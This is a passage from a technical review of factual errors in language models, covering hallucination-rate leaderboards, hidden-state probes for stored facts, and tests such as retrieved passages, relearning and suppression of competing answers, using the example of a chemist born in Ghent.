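hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)
```

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, the rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra nevertheless had the second-highest accuracy of any model.

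Suppose two models each fail to answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, either by answering wrongly or by abstaining. If the first model answers wrongly on 59% of those 30 questions and the second on 4%, the first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about one. Someone who counted only wrong answers would conclude that the first model lacks far more facts.

Counting wrong answers can even rank a model that knows less above one that knows more. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model at its maximum setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67 (percentage correct minus percentage wrong). It therefore gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it gets wrong rather than declining to answer, is roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a hallucination rate of 8%. Even if it answered only 10 of 100 questions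 correctly, it would get about 7 wrong, compared with about 12 for Fable.

Willingness to answer can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. If accuracy had not changed, the lower hallucination rate would have removed about 45% of the wrong answers without the model knowing any more facts. The firm removed many easy questions in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

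A high hallucination rate can reflect interference as well as learned guessing. A very accurate model correctly answers most of the questions that are easy for it, and the remainder may include many on which a competing fact makes a wrong answer look certain. Such a model could have a high rate even if it readily abstains. Artificial Analysis's figures cannot separate these errors from ordinary guesses, but testing each model on a matched set of invented entities at the same effort setting would show how often it answers when it has nothing to recall.

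## What probes of internal states can establish

Most of the tests so far examine a model's outputs. If its weights are public, a researcher can also look for Ghent in the hidden states the model computes before answering "Antwerp". The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states.

### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that judges whether a stated birthplace is right. The procedure has five steps:

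1. Collect a few thousand questions, attach a right or wrong answer to each, and label the pairs.
2. Run the model on each pair and save its hidden state *h* in one layer and at one position, such as the last token of the answer.
3. Fit the probe, so that it gives right answers a high probability and wrong answers a low one. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat this for other layers, and use a separate set of questions to choose the best layer.
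5. Score the probe on questions about people who appeared in neither set.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant *b*:

```
probability that the answer is right = σ(w·h + b)
```

Probes are usually scored by AUROC. An AUROC of 0.69 means that the probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 69% of random pairs, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

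Training a probe finds whatever pattern in the hidden states best predicts the labels. If wrong answers are mostly about obscure people, the probe can do well by detecting obscurity.

### Correctness, familiarity and the answer itself

Probes can have quite different targets, and a good score means something different for each:

| Target of the probe | Possible result for the chemist | What remains unknown |
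|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is correct | "Antwerp" is probably wrong | Whether the model stores Ghent |
| Whether the entity is familiar | The name is familiar | Whether the model stores the birthplace |
| Which attribute is correct | Ghent | Why the model didn't answer "Ghent" |

Only a probe for the attribute itself recovers the missing answer directly. A model's hidden states may indicate that "Antwerp" is doubtful even if the model has stored nothing about the chemist's birthplace. Familiarity is equally indirect evidence of stored knowledge, whether measured with a probe or with the geometric margin of Liang and colleagues.

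A correctness probe can replace an attribute probe if the researcher applies it to many answers to the same question. If Ghent scores higher than every other city as this chemist's birthplace, the probe has identified the birthplace.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition of knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

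```
K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs
```

*K* depends on how the researcher scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average *K* than any external score.

In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. There are two correct candidates and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs:

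| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

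The probe gives all six candidates a probability below 50%, so a yes-or-no test would have rejected them all. But the probe still ranks the two correct answers highest.

The error looks like interference between two things with the same name. But this is an easy case for a probe, because "Volvo" appears in the question and in both correct answers. A probe that just gave repeated words higher scores would also have ranked every pair correctly.

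In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They left out birthplaces, where a city, a region and a country can all be correct.

A model's right answers mostly come from questions whose answers it has learned, and its wrong answers from questions whose answers it hasn't. A probe trained on both might learn only to tell these two kinds of question apart. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the model at a temperature of 2.

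The probe gave a higher average *K* than all three external scores for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a *K* of 0.70 rather than 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

The best external score was always the probability that the model would judge a candidate correct when asked. This score did especially well for Llama, which explains Llama's small gap. Some knowledge that seems hidden when a model generates answers can therefore be accessed by asking the model to check an answer.

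### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For 56% of the questions, every sample was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model's probability for the correct answer to be below 1%.

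SLiCK, which uses 170 answers per question, would almost certainly class these facts as Unknown. Luck can explain few of the successes. A random ranking with 100 wrong candidates would put the correct answer first about 1% of the time, but the probe did so for roughly 16% (9/56) of the questions on which every sample was wrong.

The added answer came from a database, while the model generated the competing answers. A probe that had learned to favour likely answers would have ranked the added answer low. However, sampling at a temperature of 2 can produce garbled text, so the probe may have learned to favour well-formed names. One could check this by adding the name of someone else's spouse and counting how often the probe ranks that name first.

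The probe's practical benefit was small. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to sample sets that lacked it, the probe's top choice was right 32.0% of the time.

These are strong signs that models store some facts they practically never produce. The probe doesn't show what blocks those facts, and Gekhman and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible cause is cue mismatch. As with multiple choice, the model has already processed the candidate answer when the probe reads the hidden state, so a one-way link from Ghent to the chemist might be enough for the probe to identify the right answer.

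### Errors that depend on the entity

Cheang and colleagues argue that correctness probes mainly detect whether a model is drawing on stored information about the entity, which it can do even when its answer is wrong. To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the errors with their masking test.

An error is "associated" if blocking attention to the entity's name shifts the output probabilities more than it does for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

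The hidden states for associated errors looked much like those for correct answers. In layer 25 of Llama, hidden states at the last position of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers, compared with 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information about the entity reaches the last position, hidden states mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share.

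They then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the entity's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without using hidden states. This suggests that the probes largely detect familiarity. The result also fits the earlier finding that unassociated errors made up 94% of Llama's responses about the least-viewed entities.

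The same difficulty arose when the researchers trained a model to decline. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It evidently could not tell associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

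The masking test defines the two classes, so some of these differences follow from the definition. Cheang and colleagues make this point about the differences in attention, but regard the evidence from hidden states as more independent. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, because it is an average over correct answers and many of those answers must fall below it.

Neither class corresponds to one of the four explanations. An associated error could come from crosstalk, but it could also come from a false statement in the training text or from a guess based on the chemist's Flemish surname, which the model couldn't make with the name blocked. Neither class shows whether the model has stored Ghent.

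### When the output already gives the answer away

A probe can also succeed by detecting something visible in the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write conclusions to logic problems. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the ten features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for probes of hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to spot. When a keyword match decided which conclusions counted as correct, the probes and the ten features did about equally well (0.856 and 0.870). Keyword-based labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them by detecting that wording.

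The researchers then designed a task in which the form of the output could not reveal the answer. Qwen3 0.6B had to output YES or NO depending on whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It output YES all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output scores. The score of YES minus the score of NO was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it never fell below zero, even for invalid ones. Subtracting a constant from this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the linear memory's terms, the model had a large guessing bonus for YES. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe beat the score difference by only 0.008.

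These results concern logic problems and small models, and may not carry over to factual recall. A constant bias cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. A bias towards particular answers could explain some of it. If a model gives Antwerp a high score for every Belgian, subtracting each city's average score for similar people might bring Ghent to the top without a probe. The three external scores in *Inside-Out* don't include this correction.

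### Comparing a model with its peers

A probe may also detect that a question is hard for any model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this by using one model's hidden states after reading a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

On full sets of questions, probes of a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict whether it would answer correctly any better than probes of another model's hidden states. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could use signs that the other model would succeed to predict that the first would too.

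Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. They kept the original probes, because a probe trained only on these questions could predict one model's success from the other's failure. On factual questions, a model's own states now had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. They had no advantage on mathematics questions.

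Predictions were poor even with this advantage. In a version that added a larger fourth model, Gemma's results on trivia questions imply an AUROC, averaged over layers, of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best alternative.

The advantage appeared only after the early layers and grew with depth, which fits a signal from the model's own recall. These probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers, so they predict whether the model will answer correctly but do not identify the correct answer. Familiarity again explains much of the result. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their predictive power on factual questions.

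### Whether the probe solves the problem itself

A probe trained to predict the right answer might compute it instead of finding it in the model's hidden states. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) faced this problem in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* with sums such as 327 + 471. They trained probes on the same hidden states of Gemma 2 2B to predict both the first digit of the model's answer and the first digit of the correct sum. On a dataset where half of the model's answers were wrong, the best probes in the last layers were over 90% accurate for both digits.

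The hidden states also contain the two numbers in the question, so a probe could have learned to add them itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 that read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could not predict the correct sum well until much later layers. If they were doing the addition, they should have succeeded at layer 5, where both numbers were already available. The researchers suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum that the model does not fully use.

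A probe can learn to guess birthplaces, although it cannot calculate them. After training on 2,000 Belgians, it may associate Flemish surnames with Ghent and Antwerp. It could then predict Ghent for a chemist with a Flemish surname, even if the model has stored nothing about that chemist.

### Controls for birthplace probes

The best-known safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, called selectivity:

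```
selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels
```

If a probe is 90% accurate with real labels and 85% accurate with random ones, it can evidently memorise almost any labels, so the 90% is not impressive.

The random labels in a control task have to match the shortcut the researcher wants to rule out. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) points out that control tasks mainly detect probes that memorise which label usually goes with a word, which not every probe can do. A birthplace probe can, because the same cities recur as candidate answers. It could learn that "Antwerp" is usually wrong in the training data without using any information about the person.

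*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar shortcut, a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, which predicts success because earlier positions succeed more often. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the connection between labels and individual questions. For birthplaces, the researcher could shuffle the labels among people paired with the same city. A probe that did equally well after this shuffle would be relying only on how often each city is correct.

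Guesses based on a surname need a different control that uses only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces hidden states with counts of three- to five-character fragments of the input. A classifier trained on such fragments of people's names would measure how well spelling alone predicts the city.

Finding no signal for Ghent would be weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier cannot read the property at that point in the network. The information might be in another layer or position, or take a more complex form.

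None of these controls shows whether the model stored the fact during training. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering this by using OLMo 2, whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities in that text and compared them with questions about later events. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe for correctness scored 80% to 83% on the first group and 61% to 64% on the second.

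For entities that appeared exactly once in the training text, the probe scored 84%, but the model chose the right option only 54% of the time. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retrieve encoded facts, though they acknowledge that the two percentages are on different scales. For the most frequent entities, the model's percentage was higher, at 87% compared with 82% for the probe.

The comparison between seen and unseen facts is more informative, but the two groups differ in more than exposure. The seen facts are about web and academic entities, while the unseen facts are about news events. The researchers also kept only the unseen questions that three OLMo models had each failed on all 11 attempts. A closer match would be facts of the same kind about equally well-known people, with some of the facts left out of the training text.

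### Overlap and failed combinations

The studies so far look for a stored answer, but Lu and colleagues measured overlap inside the model and used it to predict errors, for example on questions about the birth year of the author of *1984*. They argue that superposition loses information when a task needs several features at once. If the vectors for those features are close together, later layers cannot separate them reliably, and the model fails to combine things it handles correctly one at a time.

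They first tested this in small transformers that learned to follow commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". In networks that had seen a wider range of commands, the vectors representing individual words were closer to right angles to each other. Within each network, overlap between the vectors for the words in a new command helped predict whether the network would get it wrong.

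They also studied facts that Llama 3.2 3B could recall in English but not always in other languages. They measured how much the hidden state for the English version of a fact overlapped with directions typical of text in the other language. Greater overlap predicted more failures, and it was a better predictor than a simple baseline in every language they tested. These failures are better evidence about recall than most errors are, because the model had already produced the same facts in English.

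The overlap in Lu and colleagues' results is between two things that the same question needs, such as a fact and a language, whereas crosstalk between two chemists involves an entity that the question never mentions. The evidence is also correlational, and Lu and colleagues note that overlap between related features can sometimes help. Their results make it more plausible that overlap causes errors in ordinary language models, but they don't show which wrong answer the overlap will produce or where it comes from.

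### Finding Ghent and tracing Antwerp

To diagnose crosstalk from a model's internal states, a researcher needs to find a signal for Ghent that guessing cannot explain and a stronger signal for Antwerp that comes from a particular competitor.

The first measurement needs people for whom the model has not stored Ghent as a birthplace. They could include invented Belgian chemists with similar names. But a probe may give every city a higher score when a name is familiar, so the researcher should compare Ghent with other cities for the same person before comparing people:

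```
chemist:         Ghent 1.8 − average of other Flemish cities 0.9 = 0.9
matched people:  Ghent 0.5 − average of other Flemish cities 0.3 = 0.2
signal for Ghent:                                      0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7
```

These made-up scores are the probe's raw scores, before σ turns them into probabilities. Whether 0.7 is large depends on how much the difference varies among the matched people. If only 5% of them have a difference that large, the result is suggestive if we tested one chemist, but unremarkable if it was the largest among 100 chemists.

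Suppose instead that the researcher tests 100 little-known chemists from Ghent, and 30 score above a threshold that 5% of the matched people exceed. Then about 26% of the chemists, (30 − 5) / (100 − 5), have a signal for Ghent that names and professions don't explain. Some of those signals may come from other stored facts, such as a job at Ghent University, so the matched group should also include real chemists who worked in Ghent but were born elsewhere.

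If the signal for Ghent, the correct answer, were only slightly weaker than the signal for Antwerp, the error would resemble those in Ravfogel and colleagues' overloaded network, where the correct answer often ranked close behind the answer the network gave. A weakly stored fact and a habit of guessing could together produce the same ranking, so the researcher also has to trace the signal for Antwerp.

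Suppose the suspected competitor is a better-known chemist with a similar name, who was born in Antwerp, studied in Leiden and worked for a dye company. If the model uses one key to look up all of a person's facts, overlap between the two chemists' keys should affect more than the birthplace. Questions about the little-known chemist's education and employer should also raise the signals for Leiden and the dye company, compared with the same questions about other chemists. A habit of naming large cities would raise only the signal for Antwerp. The test works best with unusual attributes that the two chemists don't share.

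If both signals appeared, crosstalk would be the most likely explanation, but the evidence would still be correlational. A probe can find information in a hidden state that later layers never use. To show that the competitor causes the error, the researcher would have to remove its signal and see whether the model then answers "Ghent".

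## Retrieved passages, relearning and suppression of competitors

Interventions can test causes more directly than probes, because the researcher changes something and checks whether the answer changes. Retrieval augmentation is the most familiar intervention, but researchers can learn little about the cause of an error from its simplest version. If the retrieved passage contains the chemist's birthplace, the model can copy "Ghent" from it, which corrects the error whichever of the four explanations is true.

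### Passages that leave out the answer

Suppose again that the likely competitor is the better-known chemist from Antwerp. A researcher could put a passage about either chemist before the question, after removing every clue to a birthplace. A third passage of the same length, about an unrelated person, would serve as a control. Compared with that control, the four explanations predict:

| Explanation | Passage about the chemist | Passage about the competitor |
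|---|---|---|
| Absent storage | Ghent rises no more than for people the model never stored | Ghent does not rise |
| Crosstalk | Ghent gains on Antwerp, because the lookup becomes more specific | Antwerp rises further |
| Cue mismatch | Ghent rises if the passage resembles the training text | Little change |
| Learned guessing | Little change, unless the passage suggests a different guess | Little change |

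The last column is less certain than it looks, because a passage about the competitor could also help the model tell the two chemists apart, which would lower Antwerp's score.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a related experiment on the Pythia models. Their prompts contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Between the two they inserted a Wikipedia description of a country, with the relevant capital removed. A page about the competitor's country (here, the United Kingdom) made the models repeat the false capital more often, but not significantly more than a page about an unrelated country did. For pages about the country in question (Poland), the main text reports fewer false answers, but an appendix reports no apparent influence.

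This is only weak evidence against crosstalk, because the false capital was already in the prompt. The experiment does show why the control passage matters. Inserting 128 tokens about plant biology raised Pythia 2.8B's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In one Ministral model, the same kind of text lowered the rate by 39 percentage points.

A stronger test would compare how much such passages help with facts the model has stored and with facts it hasn't. No published study appears to have done this. In the closest comparison, by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered far more of the encoded facts than of the unencoded ones.

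### Passages that contradict the model

A false passage can measure how strongly a model holds its answer, but that answer may itself be wrong. In the earlier worked example, Antwerp has a score of 6, while Ghent has 4 if the model stores a weak trace and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a passage adds *h* points to whichever city it names:

```
passage names Liège:   Liège wins if h > 6, with or without a trace of Ghent
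passage names Ghent:   Ghent wins if h > 2 with the trace, or h > 6 without it
```

The model's resistance to Liège therefore measures only how strongly it favors Antwerp. A more useful measure is the weakest hint that makes the model switch to Ghent. The researcher would need to try the same hints on similar Belgians born elsewhere, in case the model accepts Ghent just as easily for them.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested resistance in five models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99% of the time when a single false sentence preceded the question, and 85% of the time when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. This second rate was 95% for the least popular third of the subjects and 72% for the most popular third, as we would expect if frequent facts leave stronger traces.

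Jeripity Venkata also compared questions the models had originally answered correctly with those they had got wrong. In a version that reminded each model of its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Llama's wrong answers may often have been guesses, but popularity could also explain the gap, since the comparison did not control for it.

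A model can resist a false statement without having the correct answer stored. For example, Llama rejected the statement that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul, which the dates alone are enough to rule out.

A passage can also accidentally reinforce an error. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the passage. An article that gives Ghent as the chemist's birthplace but also mentions a job in Antwerp might therefore correct the model less reliably than one that doesn't mention Antwerp.

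The wording of the prompt can matter more than the strength of the memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital to the false one in 0% of cases with a standard question format, but in 95% with the opening "Of course, the capital of…". The weights were the same both times, so a single prompt cannot measure how firmly a model stores a fact.

A model can also show low resistance to a false statement in the prompt because it doesn't know the correct answer. Several small models in the study almost never produced the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one, but they also got 0% of the authors right without the false statement. Asking the question without any passage is therefore a necessary control.

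### Memory and context in the same attention heads

When a false passage overrides a correct memory, an intervention inside the model can sometimes restore it. Earlier researchers looked for separate "memory heads", attention heads that promote stored answers, and "context heads", which promote answers from the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can do both.

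In one experiment, researchers switched off individual attention heads in Gemma 2B while it answered questions about capitals. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, switching off any one of four heads raised the probability of the false answer by 11 to 18 percentage points. When a persuasive false paragraph replaced the sentence, switching off two of those heads instead lowered the probability, by 13 and 17 points.

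Combining interventions was also unreliable. With the false paragraph in the prompt, switching off the head whose removal helped most raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 12%. Switching off the top three heads raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, avoids this problem by running the model twice. It first selects a few heads that help consistently across several kinds of prompt. During the first run it saves their outputs, and during the second it adds scaled copies of those outputs, some positive and some negative. The average accuracy of Gemma 2B on six kinds of fact was:

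| Method | No false text | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use its own memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The prompts never contained the true answers, so most of these facts must have stayed in the weights while the false text overrode them. But JuICE hardly helped without false text. If an ordinary error comes from two stored facts competing, strengthening memory as a whole may strengthen both answers.

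Li and colleagues explain the mixing of roles with a two-layer transformer that learns two tasks: recalling facts and copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Training stores both kinds of association in the same matrices. When a prompt invites both, the model recalls the stored fact if

```
e^C₂ × C₄  >  e^C₁ × C₃
```

*C*₁ and *C*₂ set how much attention goes to the word to be copied and to the entity, respectively. *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly the model turns each of them into an answer. More training on a fact should raise *C*₄. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that adapters trained on many phrasings could make a model ignore codes in its prompt.

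### Relearning forgotten facts

A trace too weak to produce an answer may still make the fact easier to learn again. Psychologists call this "savings", and Hermann Ebbinghaus used it to study human memory in 1885. To test for a trace of the chemist's birthplace, a researcher would briefly train the model on that fact and on comparable facts it had never seen, then compare how quickly it learned each.

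Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, ran a careful version of this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 576 invented facts. One was that the element of an entity called Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact had three possible histories, which Zhou rotated across copies of the model:

- In the "learned" history, the model read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- In the "control" history, it read about Myrorak's registry code and about another entity whose element is zoridium, but never saw the two linked.
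- In the "wrong" history, it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

The control matters because a familiar name or answer alone might speed up learning. All copies then trained on the same stream of new facts, without reminders. After 100 steps, around the point of greatest forgetting, Zhou retrained separate copies on one fact at a time and tested them with different wording.

Across 192 facts reserved for the final test, the learned facts recovered faster than the control facts in all three repetitions of the experiment. During the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the right answer rose by an average of 0.177 more for learned facts than for control facts, which corresponds to an extra factor of about 1.19 in the odds. In a rougher comparison, learned facts needed about 0.7 fewer updates than control facts to reach a 90% probability, a difference equal to 18% of the roughly four updates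 that a completely new fact took.

Facts with the "wrong" history recovered no faster than control facts, so practice at answering the question was not enough to produce the advantage, although it could have offset some harm from the competing answer. Such harm also complicates the test for the chemist, because a strong link to Antwerp might slow the relearning of Ghent and hide a trace.

The forgetting was only partial. Before retraining, the odds of the right answer were still about 50% higher for learned facts than for control facts, so the output already showed some sign of the trace. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment may not have removed it completely. Attempts to force deeper forgetting eliminated the difference only by ruining the model.

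*Lost but not erased* (2026) found savings of a similar size in speech models that had lost their first language. The models relearned German to a fixed accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had lost a different language. The second comparison suggests that most of the advantage was specific to German. But a language is a much broader skill than a single fact, so this result shows only that savings can occur in other networks.

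Researchers can't rotate the training histories for natural facts. They could instead teach one copy of the model that the chemist was born in Ghent and another that the chemist was born in Liège, then do the same for similar people about whom the model has stored nothing. Suppose that learning Ghent as the birthplace takes 4 updates for the chemist and 6 for the others, while learning Liège takes 6 for everyone. Familiarity with the chemist would have made Liège faster to learn too, and familiarity with Ghent would have made it faster to learn for the other people. The two-update difference would suggest a link between the chemist and Ghent, provided that the chemist's name doesn't suggest Ghent.

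### Forgotten facts and newer answers

Relearning can reveal that a trace of a fact survives, but not what blocked its recall. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying the cause in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by examining both the surviving trace and the wrong answers. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When each fact appeared only as a repeated statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly.

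In 54 cases, the model failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet a sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. In these cases, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model had learned later.

This looks like interference, but O'Neill and colleagues say they have not shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered. The sentence might have stayed probable partly because the model had adapted to its invented words or its style. The training also damaged other abilities, so some failures may have had little to do with particular competitors.

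Accuracy on an earlier fact depended most on how the later facts were taught. Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repeated statements raised it by 38 percentage points, while changing how the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference. But repeated statements also changed the weights more, so they may have done more damage to the model in general.

The researchers also tried to reduce overlap between the weight changes for different facts. The overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy only went from 44.4% to 46.7%, which does not establish an improvement. This result does not rule out crosstalk, because the overlap was tiny to begin with and was measured between the weight changes, not between the entities' keys.

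A direct test would be to subtract the weight changes made when the model learned the intruding fact. If this restored the older answer, and subtracting the changes for some other fact did not, the intruding fact would be the likely cause of the error.

### Suppressing the competitor

Such a suppression test needs two comparisons. The correct answer should return more often for stored facts than for unstored ones, and more often after suppressing the suspected competitor than after an equally large random change. Associative-memory theory predicts that if Ghent's trace is strong enough, Ghent will often become the top answer once its competitor is suppressed.

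Whether the correct answer ranks first after the competitor is removed is a better measure than the proportional rise in its probability. In the worked example, removing Antwerp multiplies Ghent's probability by about 3.6 if the model stores Ghent as the answer and by 5 if it doesn't, because softmax redistributes Antwerp's probability among the remaining cities.

Trained models already suppress some competitors. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In OLMo 2 13B, the middle layers favoured that answer and later layers favoured the correct one. When the question had no such competitor, the correct answer led throughout the layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced an attention head that lowers the score of a competing entity in the prompt. Its effect was weak midway through training, when the model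 performed badly, and became much stronger as performance recovered.

Researchers have also tried to suppress competitors from outside. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied errors in which common associations override part of a question. In one example, a model asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Their method, CoDA, hides the neglected word, here "African", and subtracts the resulting log-probabilities from the original ones:

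```
adjusted score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question with the word hidden)
```

CoDA raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8% on NQ-Swap, which tests whether a model follows an altered passage. Because the passage supplies the answer, the gain does not show that the model recovered a stored fact. Zhang and colleagues did not compare CoDA with random suppression or test it separately on facts the model had never stored.

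CoDA would also remove guesses more readily than crosstalk. If the model tends to name Antwerp for any Belgian, it still does so when we hide the chemist's name, and the subtraction cancels that tendency. Crosstalk from a person with a similar name disappears when we hide the name, so the subtraction doesn't cancel it and Antwerp remains the top answer.

Another approach removes parts of the weights. *The Truth is in There* (2023) found that deleting the minor components of selected weight matrices corrected some factual errors, mostly about facts rare in the training data. The deleted components sometimes encoded a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong city when the question asks for a city, as we would expect if they carried crosstalk.

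They may instead have stored a general bias toward certain answers. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) trained a linear associative memory on data in which every input sometimes led to the same wrong output. The memory stored this shared error in a single direction of its matrix, and deleting that direction restored the right answers. Like the guessing bonus *g*, the error did not come from similarity between keys.

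The clearest recovery of suppressed facts comes from model editing, where researchers know both the original answer and its replacement. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single mask, which switches off a small set of weights, reversed more than 70% of edits not used to design it. The MLP layers still encoded the original facts, and the edits worked by drawing too much attention. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%. However, competitors that arise naturally may work differently from these deliberate edits.

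### Interfering features

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether one concept can affect another just because their directions overlap. They used sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into more interpretable features, to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. They then pushed the hidden state along one feature's direction and measured how far the output probabilities moved towards words associated with the other feature.

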